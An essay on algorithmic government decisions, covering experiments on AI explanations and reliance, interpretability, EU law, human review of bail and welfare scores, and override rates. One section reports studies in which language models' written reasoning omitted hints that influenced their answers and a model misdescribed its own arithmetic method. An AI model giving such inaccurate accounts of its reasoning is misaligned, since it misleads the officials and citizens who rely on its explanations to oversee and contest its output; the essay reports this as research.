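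Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They had 1,626 participants judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. One group saw the AI's answer with its confidence, and other groups also saw explanations. On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time, people who saw its confidence were right 89% of the time, and people who also saw its main reasons were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when a human expert wrote them. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

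More recent experiments use fluent explanations written by language models, but the results are much the same. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect predictions, and did not meaningfully change how accurate people were. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants became more accurate after seeing an AI's answer. Seeing its explanation as well made them more confident but no more accurate.

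Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, did find a gain. They asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 on cars chosen so that the advice was right 75% of the time. The researchers randomly decided who saw explanations:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

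Explanations made people about three percentage points more accurate overall. But there is no sign that explanations helped people spot mistakes. People who saw them overrode wrong advice less often, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. They followed more advice overall, and most of it was right. They would have done better still by following all of it, because the advice was right more often than any group, and no group was right more than 67% of the time.

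A welfare office may fare worse, because fraud is rare. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and that the score flags 160 of these along with 5% of the 9,800 honest ones. It then flags 650 claims, of which only about a quarter are fraudulent. If caseworkers behaved like the participants in the car experiment, they would decide correctly on about 47% of flagged claims, with or without explanations. Real caseworkers might become more sceptical after seeing many false flags. But an explanation that only makes people agree with the score more often is useless here, and may be harmful.

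Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants separate assessments of each car, one based on its photographs and one on its specifications. When the two agreed, people followed the overall advice more often, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Showing people both assessments reduced their overrides of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. A caseworker could easily make the same mistake with a fraud score backed by two supporting analyses.

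Some studies are more encouraging. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), an algorithm selected which of a language model's analyses to show people who were predicting incomes or reoffending, and this significantly reduced their reliance on wrong recommendations. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a study in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable. Knowing the subject may help too. In an experiment on predicting reoffending described in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), explanations of how much each factor contributed worked best for people with some knowledge of the task.

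People can also catch an AI's errors in tasks like those officials do. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI to check, requirement by requirement, whether a court could rule against someone. They caught most of the AI's mistakes and generally did better than either the AI or people working alone. The study does not show how much explanations contributed.

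Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's reliance on an AI depends less on whether it gives an explanation than on whether they can verify its claims themselves. This would explain much of the pattern. If the explanation of the cleaner's score mentions a gap between two income records, her caseworker can open both and find the late December wages, but if it mentions only "an unusual pattern of employment", he can only decide whether that sounds convincing. Most of these experiments tested lay people on short online tasks, so they don't show how well a trained caseworker with time to open the records would do.

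### Does a language model state its real reasons?

With a language model, the caseworker also has to ask whether its explanation describes what produced the answer. Marusich and colleagues changed only the final instruction in GPT-4o's prompt to get explanations in three styles, ranging from neutral to extremely persuasive. The model gave the same prediction in all three styles for 56 of 58 people in the income data and 55 of 58 students. A confident tone is therefore poor evidence that the prediction has strong grounds.

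In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only about 25% of such cases, and that of DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

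The welfare office could run a similar test by adding a note to some files saying that a previous caseworker distrusted the claimant. If the ratings rise but the written reasons mention only income, the reasons are incomplete. Like other audits that vary a model's inputs, this test would reveal only influences that someone thought to check.

Both of those models date from early 2025 and are far behind the best ones of late 2026, but the problem does not necessarily fade as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

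### Looking inside the model

Some researchers study a model's internal representations to avoid relying on the explanations it generates. These representations are patterns of numerical activity inside the network that correspond to concepts or steps in a calculation. Researchers can sometimes find a pattern that represents a particular concept, change it, and see whether the answer changes as predicted. This is better evidence of what drove the answer than the model's written explanation.

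*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, an Anthropic paper also from 2025, examined how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The answer was right, and the explanation was the kind a person would give, but the model had not calculated the sum that way.

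The same work shows that the method is far from routine inspection. The researchers got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then saw only part of the computation. They worked largely with a more readable stand-in for the model, so Rudin's question about whether an explanation matches the original applies here too. They could, however, test their findings by intervening in the original model.

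An outside checker might use such work to confirm that a fraud score depends on a claimant's nationality. The checker cannot yet use it to show that nationality had no effect, because the effect might come through a part of the network that nobody understands. The checker would also need access to the model's internals, which a supplier may refuse to give, and specialists who can interpret them.

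### Readable to whom?

Even if the specialists could explain every score to one another, Danaher would not be satisfied, because a model that only trained specialists can interpret does not give citizens the understanding he thinks legitimacy requires. The cleaner would have to take the specialists' word for what the model did, and so would a court. Danaher doubts that judges or citizens would have the confidence to challenge it.

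The points list comes closest to meeting his demand. The cleaner can add up her own points and object to getting one for the office's mistake. Other citizens can argue about whether moving twice in a year should count against anyone. A sum of twenty curves may be just as faithful to what the office's computer does, and a statistician would rightly call it interpretable, but the cleaner would need the statistician to explain it to her.

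## Should opaque algorithms be kept out of public decisions?

When the people an algorithm affects cannot check it, and the official who uses it cannot tell whether it is better than her own judgment, a government could choose not to use it. Blocking, dismantling or refusing algocratic systems is called resistance. Danaher argues against it, but a newer argument for refusal is stronger than the one he addressed.

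### Morozov's information boycott

In a 2014 article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher presented the threat of algocracy as his reconstruction of an argument by the critic Evgeny Morozov. *The Real Privacy Problem*, Morozov's 2013 essay for MIT Technology Review, described governments that collect data about citizens and use it to steer their behaviour without having to argue with them. One example was Italy's *redditometro*, or income meter, which analyses receipts and spending patterns and flags people who spend more than they claim to earn. Morozov expected tax collectors to want technology companies' records too, once most people paid by phone.

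Morozov uses the image of barbed wire to describe how this constrains people over time. The more they reveal, the more closely institutions can fit their choices to a model of the good taxpayer or patient. People don't notice because they still feel free to go where they like. Morozov thinks nobody in particular is to blame, since the constraints come from capitalism, bureaucracy and risk management, all sped up by automation. He therefore has little faith in giving people legal control over their data or letting them sell it, since they would be just as constrained if the same institutions ended up with the data.

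He wants citizens to respond politically, by exposing the undemocratic side of data-driven government and sometimes accepting more risk and inefficiency for the sake of democracy. He also wants them to "sabotage the system", mainly by refusing to track themselves. If enough people stopped recording their calories and movements, he suggests, policymakers might have to deal with the causes of obesity instead of nudging individuals.

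The boycott suits fitness apps better than tax agencies, because a baker can't legally withhold her accounts from the state. Morozov also points out that once many people track themselves, insurers will treat those who refuse as if they had something to hide, and charge them more. He means this as a reason not to start sharing, but it also implies that a small boycott would mostly hurt the boycotters. His call to politicise the issue is more useful in the tax case, because the baker can campaign for parliament to abolish the income meter.

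### What refusal would cost

One of Danaher's two objections to resistance is practical. The technologies that supply algocratic systems with data are everywhere, and people depend on them so much at home and at work that they stop noticing what else the data could be used for. Dismantling these technologies looks hopeless, and he expects it to get harder as the devices become smaller and more common.

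This is a good objection to abolishing data collection but a weaker one to banning algorithms from particular decisions. Nobody could remove every phone and card reader from a country, but a legislature could forbid judges to consult a risk score, and the defence could appeal if a judge used one anyway.

Danaher gives more weight to what would be lost by refusing to use opaque algorithms. Electricity grids that monitor demand can make better use of wind and solar power. Tax agencies are often short of staff, and their inspectors may miss connections between separate sets of financial data that an algorithm could search without tiring. When tax evaders go undetected, public services lose revenue.

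The electricity grid example doesn't help his case much. The grid coerces nobody, so someone who wants opaque models out of courtrooms has no reason to object to it. The tax agency is a harder case because it does coerce people, and if its algorithm really finds more evaders, removing the algorithm costs honest taxpayers money.

### Would refusal protect minorities?

Refusing to use opaque algorithms might also make government less fair. Danaher takes this argument from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whose distinction between interpretable and non-interpretable systems he also uses. Officers who decide whom to stop at an airport may be biased against a minority without knowing it. Zarsky thinks automation protects minorities because it leaves less room for officers' discretion and intuition. He also suggests that some of the unease about automated profiling comes from a privileged majority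 who prefer human officers because they can rely on them to stop other people instead.

Danaher stops short of endorsing this. Developers have to translate a task into steps and then into code, and their biases can enter along the way. He adds that developers who watch for bias may be able to reduce it.

A model's risk ratings can depend heavily on which cases it is trained on. Suppose a city has 1,000 immigrant-owned shops and 1,000 others, and 10% of each group evade tax. Inspectors who distrust immigrants have audited 300 of the immigrant-owned shops and only 100 of the others, choosing at random within each group. They have caught 30 evaders in the first group and 10 in the second. If the agency trains a model on all 2,000 shops to predict which ones get caught, the model will rate immigrant-owned shops three times as risky. If the agency trains it only on the audited shops, the model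 will find a rate of 10% in both groups.

The same records can therefore preserve the inspectors' bias or remove it, depending on what the developers train the model to predict. The developers have to know how the inspectors chose, and real inspectors rarely choose at random, even within a group. So Zarsky's argument justifies comparing the algorithm's bias with the officials', but not assuming that the algorithm will have less. It also does not justify opacity, because a published points list limits an officer's discretion as much as a secret score does.

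### The case against predicting individuals

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a stronger case for refusal in *Against Predictive Optimization*, and opacity is only a small part of their argument. They object to what they call predictive optimization, the use of machine learning to predict something about a person's future in order to decide what to do with that person. A college does this if it uses a model to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the best predictions. Admitting everyone above a certain test score doesn't count, nor does using a model that copies admissions officers' past decisions.

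The method is attractive because it seems to remove politics from policy. Officials don't have to argue about who deserves a place, since the best policy is the one that predicts the chosen outcome most accurately.

Wang and colleagues imagine a state, West Dakota, that abolishes its minimum driving age and instead uses a model to predict whether each applicant will have an accident in the next year. The state hopes to cut accidents among teenage drivers by 15% while licensing 10% more teenagers. But wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so poorer teenagers get fewer licences, and some families move to improve their children's scores. Accidents are rare, so the developers used speeding violations as a stand-in, and they had no data on drivers under 16. Teenagers who pass come to think of themselves as safe and take more risks. Those who fail can appeal, but nobody can tell them what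 counted against them.

A readable model would solve only the last of these problems, even if the state gave every applicant the formula.

To see whether real systems have similar problems, Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight of the most consequential, including COMPAS and the Allegheny child-welfare tool. They make seven objections. Some are familiar by now, such as that developers measure the wrong outcome or that people learn to game the score. They also bring new evidence:

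- **Data from elsewhere.** The Public Safety Assessment, the score in the Dane County trial, rests on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is more than ten times rarer than in those cases. A label that meant a 10% chance of violence in the original data might mean less than 1% there, so a court that jailed 100 people with that label would probably be jailing at least 99 who would have harmed nobody.
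- **Exaggerated accuracy.** Epic, a large American health-technology company, claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis. After hundreds of hospitals had adopted it, an outside study found 0.63. Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.
- **The price of appeals.** These systems save money because people no longer look at each case, but a fair appeal requires somebody to look. If an agency automates 10,000 decisions that used to take an hour each, and 1,500 people appeal at four hours a hearing, it loses 6,000 of the 10,000 hours it saved.

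Wang and colleagues also dispute an argument by Kleinberg and others that many policy problems are like deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one has no effect on the rain, so a good forecast is all you need. They have not come across a policy problem that works this way. High bail, for example, may make a defendant more likely to reoffend.

Wang and colleagues argue for a presumption against such systems rather than a ban. At present, critics must show that a system does harm. Wang and colleagues would make developers and public bodies show that it doesn't, and would block any proposal without that evidence. *AI cannot predict the future* describes their rubric of 27 questions, which campaigners can use to challenge a system and developers can use to check their own. In the 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues call predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", while in the abstract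 of the 2024 version they claim instead that its problems cause it to "fail on its own terms".

### Are the benefits real?

If Wang and colleagues are right, Danaher overestimates what we would lose by refusing to use opaque algorithms, since many of the promised benefits don't exist. But he thinks algorithms often do better than the officials who would otherwise decide, while much of the evidence against algorithms compares them with their developers' promises. Epic's tool could fall well short of its advertising and still catch cases of sepsis that busy doctors miss. Wang and colleagues also drew their objections from past controversies, which can show how these systems fail but not how often. For some of the eight systems, they had only partial or circumstantial evidence, often because the developers had disclosed so little.

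One of their objections, that nobody can predict social outcomes accurately with or without machine learning, applies equally to officials. If so, a judge who jails a man on a hunch about his future has no better grounds than a judge who follows a score. This seems to me a better argument for relying less on anyone's predictions than for giving the decision back to the judge.

A court worried about missed hearings could send every defendant a reminder, and a state worried about teenage drivers could ban them all from driving at night. Such rules are crude, and the driving ban restricts careful teenagers along with reckless ones. But a teenager knows what the rule is and when it will stop applying to her.

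The definition also leaves out much of what Danaher has in mind. A tax audit looks for evasion that has already happened, so a model that selects audits isn't strictly predicting anyone's future (although Wang and colleagues use a Dutch fraud detector as a cautionary example). The definition doesn't mention opacity either, so it covers a court's use of a three-rule model that anyone can read to predict arrests, but not an opaque model that grades essays by imitating human graders. Wang and colleagues don't claim that everything outside the definition is legitimate.

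Their argument therefore works best against particular uses, especially those where a wrong prediction can lead to someone losing their liberty or their child. In those cases it is reasonable to demand evidence before a tool is used. But officials go on making mistakes while a good tool waits for approval. A randomised trial like Dane County's limits this harm, since the court can use the tool in some cases while it finds out whether the tool helps.

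### What courts and legislatures have refused

The Dutch ruling against SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, is probably the best-known legal victory for resistance to opaque algorithms. The court relied on the right to private life. Officials at the social affairs ministry devised the system in 2014, and four local authorities used it to draw up lists of suspects, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). The American Society of International Law reports that Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned the court that SyRI threatened the rights of the poorest in particular.

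The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) reports that the judges objected to the legislation behind the system. According to the headnote to a legal commentary by Dommering (2020), the court declared the legislation non-binding, while ASIL describes the result as an order to stop using SyRI. On either account, the state lost its legal basis for running the system.

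But the ruling did not prevent similar legislation. The Dutch government did not appeal, and later in 2020 the lower house of parliament passed a bill that let public bodies pool data to look for fraud and organised crime. Opponents called it "Super SyRI", and it later became law. The ruling also did not help people whom other systems had already harmed. Since 2013 the Netherlands had used a separate algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Wang and colleagues report that it wrongly accused 30,000 parents, often because of incorrect data, and led to debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

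The European Union's AI Act of 2024 refuses whole categories of use, and its bans have applied since February 2025. Several of them limit what public bodies can do, but each leaves something in place:

| What the Act forbids | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Supporting a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime |
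| Scoring people on their social behaviour, if this leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated context | Evaluating people for a specific lawful purpose |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Doing so for medical or safety reasons |
| Identifying people live by their faces or other biometric data in public places, for law enforcement | Doing so to find certain victims, prevent an attack or locate suspects in serious crimes |

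These bans depend on what a system does, not on whether it is opaque. The Act forbids a machine-learning model that predicts crime from personality traits alone, even if anyone can read the model. It permits an opaque model that scores benefit claims, though it classes such systems as high-risk and attaches duties to their use. The first ban applies only to predictions based "solely" on such traits, so police may avoid it by starting from a fact that links the person to a crime.

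California's September 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone has a similar limit. An employer can presumably still act on an AI's recommendation if a person makes the decision, so the protection depends on how seriously that person reviews the recommendation.

Public criticism can remove a system without a ban. After critics published evidence of racial bias in Allegheny County's tool for deciding which families social workers should investigate, Oregon withdrew a similar tool. This is close to what Morozov meant by politicising the issue, and it didn't require a boycott.

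### Does refusal get harder with time?

Danaher expects resistance to become less practical as data collection spreads. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, sees a deeper problem in software's ability to remove the opportunity to disobey. People can break a law against trespassing and face the penalty, but they can't walk through a locked door. Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, where people spend most of their lives online and software makes it impossible to break the rules. Nobody there can steal or send a forbidden message, so the rulers don't need to publish their rules or persuade anyone to follow them.

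Lazar thinks ordinary law protects people partly by accident. It relies on most people complying voluntarily, so they have to know what it requires. They can also break it, so they can defy it openly and invite others to join them. A system that blocks or punishes every breach would work without publicity or voluntary compliance, and people could resist it only if someone designed it to allow that. Lazar connects the ability to resist with authority, because if people could resist a government without suffering much for it and choose not to, that is some sign that they accept it.

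He writes mainly about platforms and other software through which people deal with one another, and he explicitly leaves out the models that judges and agencies consult. His point applies more easily to the websites governments use to deal with citizens. If taxpayers can file only through an online form that rejects any return with an amount withheld in protest, they can't use the return to protest.

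People sometimes lose nothing of value when they can no longer break a rule. One of Lazar's examples is a virtual world that stops users from groping one another's avatars, and hardly anyone would want that option back. But he argues that rulers also make bad rules, and that moral progress requires people to be able to contest the rules themselves.

Governments could prevent disobedience long before they had algorithms. When employers deduct income tax from wages, most workers can't refuse to pay it, but they can still vote, sue and march. Lazar accepts that walls and locks have always prevented disobedience too, but thinks software is much easier to adjust and to tailor to each person. He also doubts that existing technology can achieve perfect control. Some hackers will always find a way around it, though this does little for protesters who need other people to see them and join in. Even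 so, he doesn't want to abolish algorithmic power. He thinks people gain too much from it to give it up, and that the relationships it shapes need governing.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly in the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments have had to give their citizens some attention because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI takes over most of that work, a state could function without most people's cooperation, and strikes and mass resignations would put much less pressure on it. This could happen without any machine seizing power, because each replacement can look sensible at the time and competition puts those who hold back at a disadvantage.

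This forecast concerns systems far more capable than a fraud score, and it is hard to know how much governments' responsiveness to citizens depends on needing their work. Oil states offer a rough comparison, because they can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much. Many are autocratic, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore keep a government answerable to its citizens even when it does not depend on them. Citizens might also use capable AI to scrutinise officials and organise opposition, although this would help only while elections and courts could still hold officials to account.

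An agency can also refuse a system more easily if it keeps its staff able to work without it. A court can drop a bail score immediately if its judges still know how to set bail without one, but a tax agency whose inspectors can no longer work without a model's scores can't do the same, even if a court finds the model unlawful. To keep refusal possible, the agency would have to keep paying some inspectors to choose audits without the software, even in years when the software works well.

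## Does human review keep people in charge?

Most governments that use algorithms have a person check each output or hear complaints afterwards, with the power to change the result. Human review is probably the most common form of accommodation, which means keeping algocratic systems while trying to preserve people's participation and understanding. Danaher places it on the border between accommodation and resistance, because a reviewer who can cancel an output can prevent the software from deciding that case.

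### Notice, a hearing and an impartial judge

Danaher discusses two proposals based on due process, the principle that people are entitled to fair treatment in decisions that affect their rights. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale are concerned about automated credit scores, which can unfairly mark someone as a bad risk. They want regulators to oversee the scoring systems and the public to be able to see how they work. They say there is no credible evidence for one possible objection, that people would then game the scores.

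Kate Crawford, a scholar of media and technology, and Jason Schultz, a legal scholar, cover many more uses of prediction. They want people to have the right to be notified that an algorithm has targeted them, to examine the evidence and the algorithm's logic at a hearing, and to appeal to an impartial adjudicator such as a court. The tax agency would have to tell the baker that software had picked her, show her what counted against her, and defend its decision before a judge if she appealed.

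"Human review" covers two different jobs. A caseworker may check every output before it takes effect, usually quickly and with little information beyond the file. A tribunal sees a case only after somebody complains, and that person usually brings new information, such as the bakery's coffee sales. Crawford and Schultz mainly propose tribunals, but most research on how well reviewers perform is about people in the caseworker's position.

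### Danaher's dilemma

Danaher doubts that human review can preserve participation and comprehension. He argues that if an algorithm is opaque, the reviewer cannot assess its reasoning either. A legislature could permit only interpretable systems, but this might sacrifice some of the benefits of algorithms, and the companies and agencies that profit from opaque systems would resist. Such a rule would also be hard to impose once opaque systems dominated a field.

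Even if the legislature succeeds, Danaher thinks few citizens could assess an interpretable system by themselves, so citizens and courts would rely on experts to explain it. The threat of algocracy would then become the threat of epistocracy. Governments already depend on experts, but he cites research on a "big data divide" which suggests that data mining may widen the gap, because the benefits go to whoever controls the large datasets.

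His first objection assumes that a reviewer has to follow the algorithm's reasoning. A tribunal can instead decide the case again from the evidence. It can examine the baker's accounts and find that she owes nothing without knowing why a model flagged her. This works less well when the algorithm's output is itself the main evidence, as with a prediction that a defendant will miss court. The judge can form her own view of him, but she may have no way of telling whether her view is better than the score.

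The second objection is too quick to equate relying on experts with being ruled by them. When an engineer gives evidence about a collapsed bridge, the judge still decides who was at fault. Experts would come closer to ruling if they all worked for the agency or its supplier, since nobody could then give the court a competing account. A baker who could afford her own statistician, or have the court appoint one, would be much better placed. Danaher's dilemma is therefore a strong argument against expecting an unaided reviewer to understand everything, but a weaker one against review by a body with its own evidence and advice.

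### How European law treats automated decisions

The law Danaher cites is Article 15 of the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive. He describes it as requiring human review of automated systems that could substantially affect someone's life. Its wording was narrower. It gave people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based "solely" on automated processing that evaluated aspects of them, such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. It allowed exceptions for certain contracts and for decisions authorised by law, provided that other measures protected the person's interests.

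The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, kept this approach in Article 22. It allows solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

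The word "solely" creates an obvious way around the rule, since an agency could have a clerk approve every output without reading it. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidance that requires reviewers to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to make more than a token gesture. But someone still has to check whether a particular clerk's involvement is more than token.

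In December 2023 the European Court of Justice closed part of this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA would not reveal how it had weighted her data, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without protection, because the lender did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA, which did, would not have had to tell her.

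The case concerned a private contract, but its reasoning could plausibly extend to an agency whose officials nearly always follow a supplier's score. It would then matter how much the score determines what they do, not just whether a person signs the letter.

In February 2025, the Court ruled on the right to an explanation of automated decisions in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because an automated assessment found her a poor credit risk. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. The welfare office could similarly tell the cleaner that a slightly higher declared income would have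 spared her an investigation. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or a data protection authority, which then weighs the competing rights.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that public bodies use for benefits, policing and justice. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret or disregard their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Public bodies using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most high-risk uses, people seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the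 decision.

Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties on high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (2026). As of October 2026, the new start dates were 2 December 2027 for uses such as scoring benefit claims and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

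Under the directive, a person had to do little more than take part in the decision. The later rules require the person to be competent and to have real influence, so whether an agency complies is an empirical question.

### Do people trust an algorithm more than an expert?

One worry is that human reviewers will accept anything a computer recommends. Another is that they will accept its recommendations mainly when these confirm their prejudices, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call "selective adherence". They tested for both in the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*.

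In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's first experiment, 605 participants received a prediction about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the teachers. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's. A second experiment with 904 people had the same result, and the researchers reported no evidence of automation bias.

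Their comparison shows only that the word "algorithm" gave the advice no extra weight. Participants could still have followed bad advice from both sources too readily. This matters in an office where caseworkers decided without any recommendation before the algorithm was introduced.

The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again whether the prediction came from a machine or a person made no significant difference. A reviewer like this would do harm that is hard to see. Suppose an algorithm wrongly flags 100 immigrant shopkeepers and 100 others for audits, and inspectors cancel 40 of the wrong flags against the others but only 20 against the immigrants. The algorithm made the same number of mistakes about each group, but after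 review 80 immigrants and 60 others are wrongly audited.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and did not find selective adherence. They ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and they suggest the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the finding gives some support to the AI Act's emphasis on awareness, although awareness that depends on a national scandal may not last. Another possible explanation is that civil servants behave differently from the general public in this kind of task.

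### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

A technical fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool provided a natural test of whether professionals notice errors. After the county introduced the tool, the fault made it miscalculate some scores. The call workers who answer the county's hotline and decide which reports to investigate saw the wrong scores, and researchers could later work out the correct ones.

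*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the tool changed workers' decisions, but that they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. A follow-up by Chouldechova and her co-authors (2022) used the same fault and similarly found that decisions became better aligned with the algorithm's assessments overall, but that workers resisted the tool more when it had misestimated the risk.

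The workers had information besides the score, because they spoke to callers and could look up a family's history. If a family with a long record of serious reports received a low score, a worker could see that something was wrong without knowing how the model worked. This is good evidence against the claim that people who use an algorithm inevitably stop thinking for themselves.

The study doesn't show that the workers made the right decision about each child. The researchers compared the displayed score with the score the tool should have produced, but even the intended score could be a poor guide to whether a child was in danger. The fault may also have been unusually easy to notice. A clerical error that contradicts the file is easier to catch than a correctly calculated score that underestimates a family's risk because the model's training data included no similar families.

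### Judges who override a bail score

Judges have done much worse with an algorithm that was working as its designers intended. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied what happens when judges override the algorithm's bail recommendations. The research organisation NBER, which published the working paper, says in its summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, that the cases came from one American city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw a risk score, a recommendation on whether to release each defendant, and a series of reports. The researchers developed new methods to account for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants.

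They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Such a judge might sincerely believe she had noticed something special about a defendant, even though her overrides did not make her decisions more accurate.

The other 10% of judges were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues offer some evidence that this was because these judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to striking events. This result agrees with the deference calculation, in which an inspector's overrides helped only if more than half of them were correct.

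The two field studies suggest that a reviewer needs useful information beyond the score, as well as the power to reject it. The call workers could compare a faulty score with records that contradicted it. Most of the judges, however, were trying to improve on a score that had already used the most informative facts in the file, and the remaining facts apparently distracted them more than they helped.

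A court could use these results to let only the best judges override the score, but it would have to identify them first. That takes many decisions per judge, because a judge who looks excellent after 50 overrides may just have been lucky. Estlund's objection also applies. A judge's power to decide comes from her office, so evidence that an algorithm predicts better doesn't by itself entitle anyone to take that power away. But the evidence would give a legislature a good reason to narrow her discretion or to require written reasons for every override.

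### Who gets the blame

A reviewer may agree with an algorithm because she finds it convincing, or because agreeing is safer for her. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%.

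Albright thinks the recommendations may have worked by reducing the judges' liability for mistakes. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, the judge can point out that the official recommendation was release. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article on judges in states such as Kentucky, reports that adding recommendations changed their decisions even though the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. The recommendations gave the judges no new information about the defendants, only advice on how to act on the same level of risk and the system's backing if they followed it.

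Fear of being blamed for an override makes a reviewer wait until she is more certain that the algorithm is wrong. If a mistaken override would hurt her career as much as a mistaken agreement, she will override whenever she thinks the algorithm is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override would hurt her career four times as much, she will wait until she is 80% sure. She could then approve dozens of recommendations that she thinks are probably wrong.

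Managers' choices affect how much harder or riskier it is to override a score than to accept it. An office discourages overrides when it requires a written justification for each one but none for agreement, or when it disciplines only people who depart from the score. It could reduce this pressure by asking for reasons in a random sample of both overrides and agreements.

### What an override rate can show

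Agencies often defend their systems by saying that officials are free to disagree, and critics reply that officials rarely do. One example is Spain's VioGén system, which estimates the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. Police officers can change its rating, but officials told the New York Times that officers accept it about 95% of the time (*An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her*, 2024).

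Overrides were rarer still in Poland, where from 2014 a computer sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, reported in 2019 that clerks changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. It attributed this to the clerks' lack of time, their fear of what supervisors would say and their belief that the process was objective. The government has since abandoned the system.

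Neither rate shows by itself how well people reviewed the cases. Suppose three offices each handle 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and the algorithm is wrong in 100 of them:

| | Overrides | Mistakes corrected | Correct results spoiled | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office that overrides carefully | 50 | 45 | 5 | 60 |
| Office that overrides at random | 50 | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| Office that never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

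The first two offices both accept the algorithm's output 95% of the time, but the second makes more than twice as many mistakes as the first. It also does worse than the office that never overrides the algorithm. Someone who wants more overrides could therefore end up praising the least competent reviewers.

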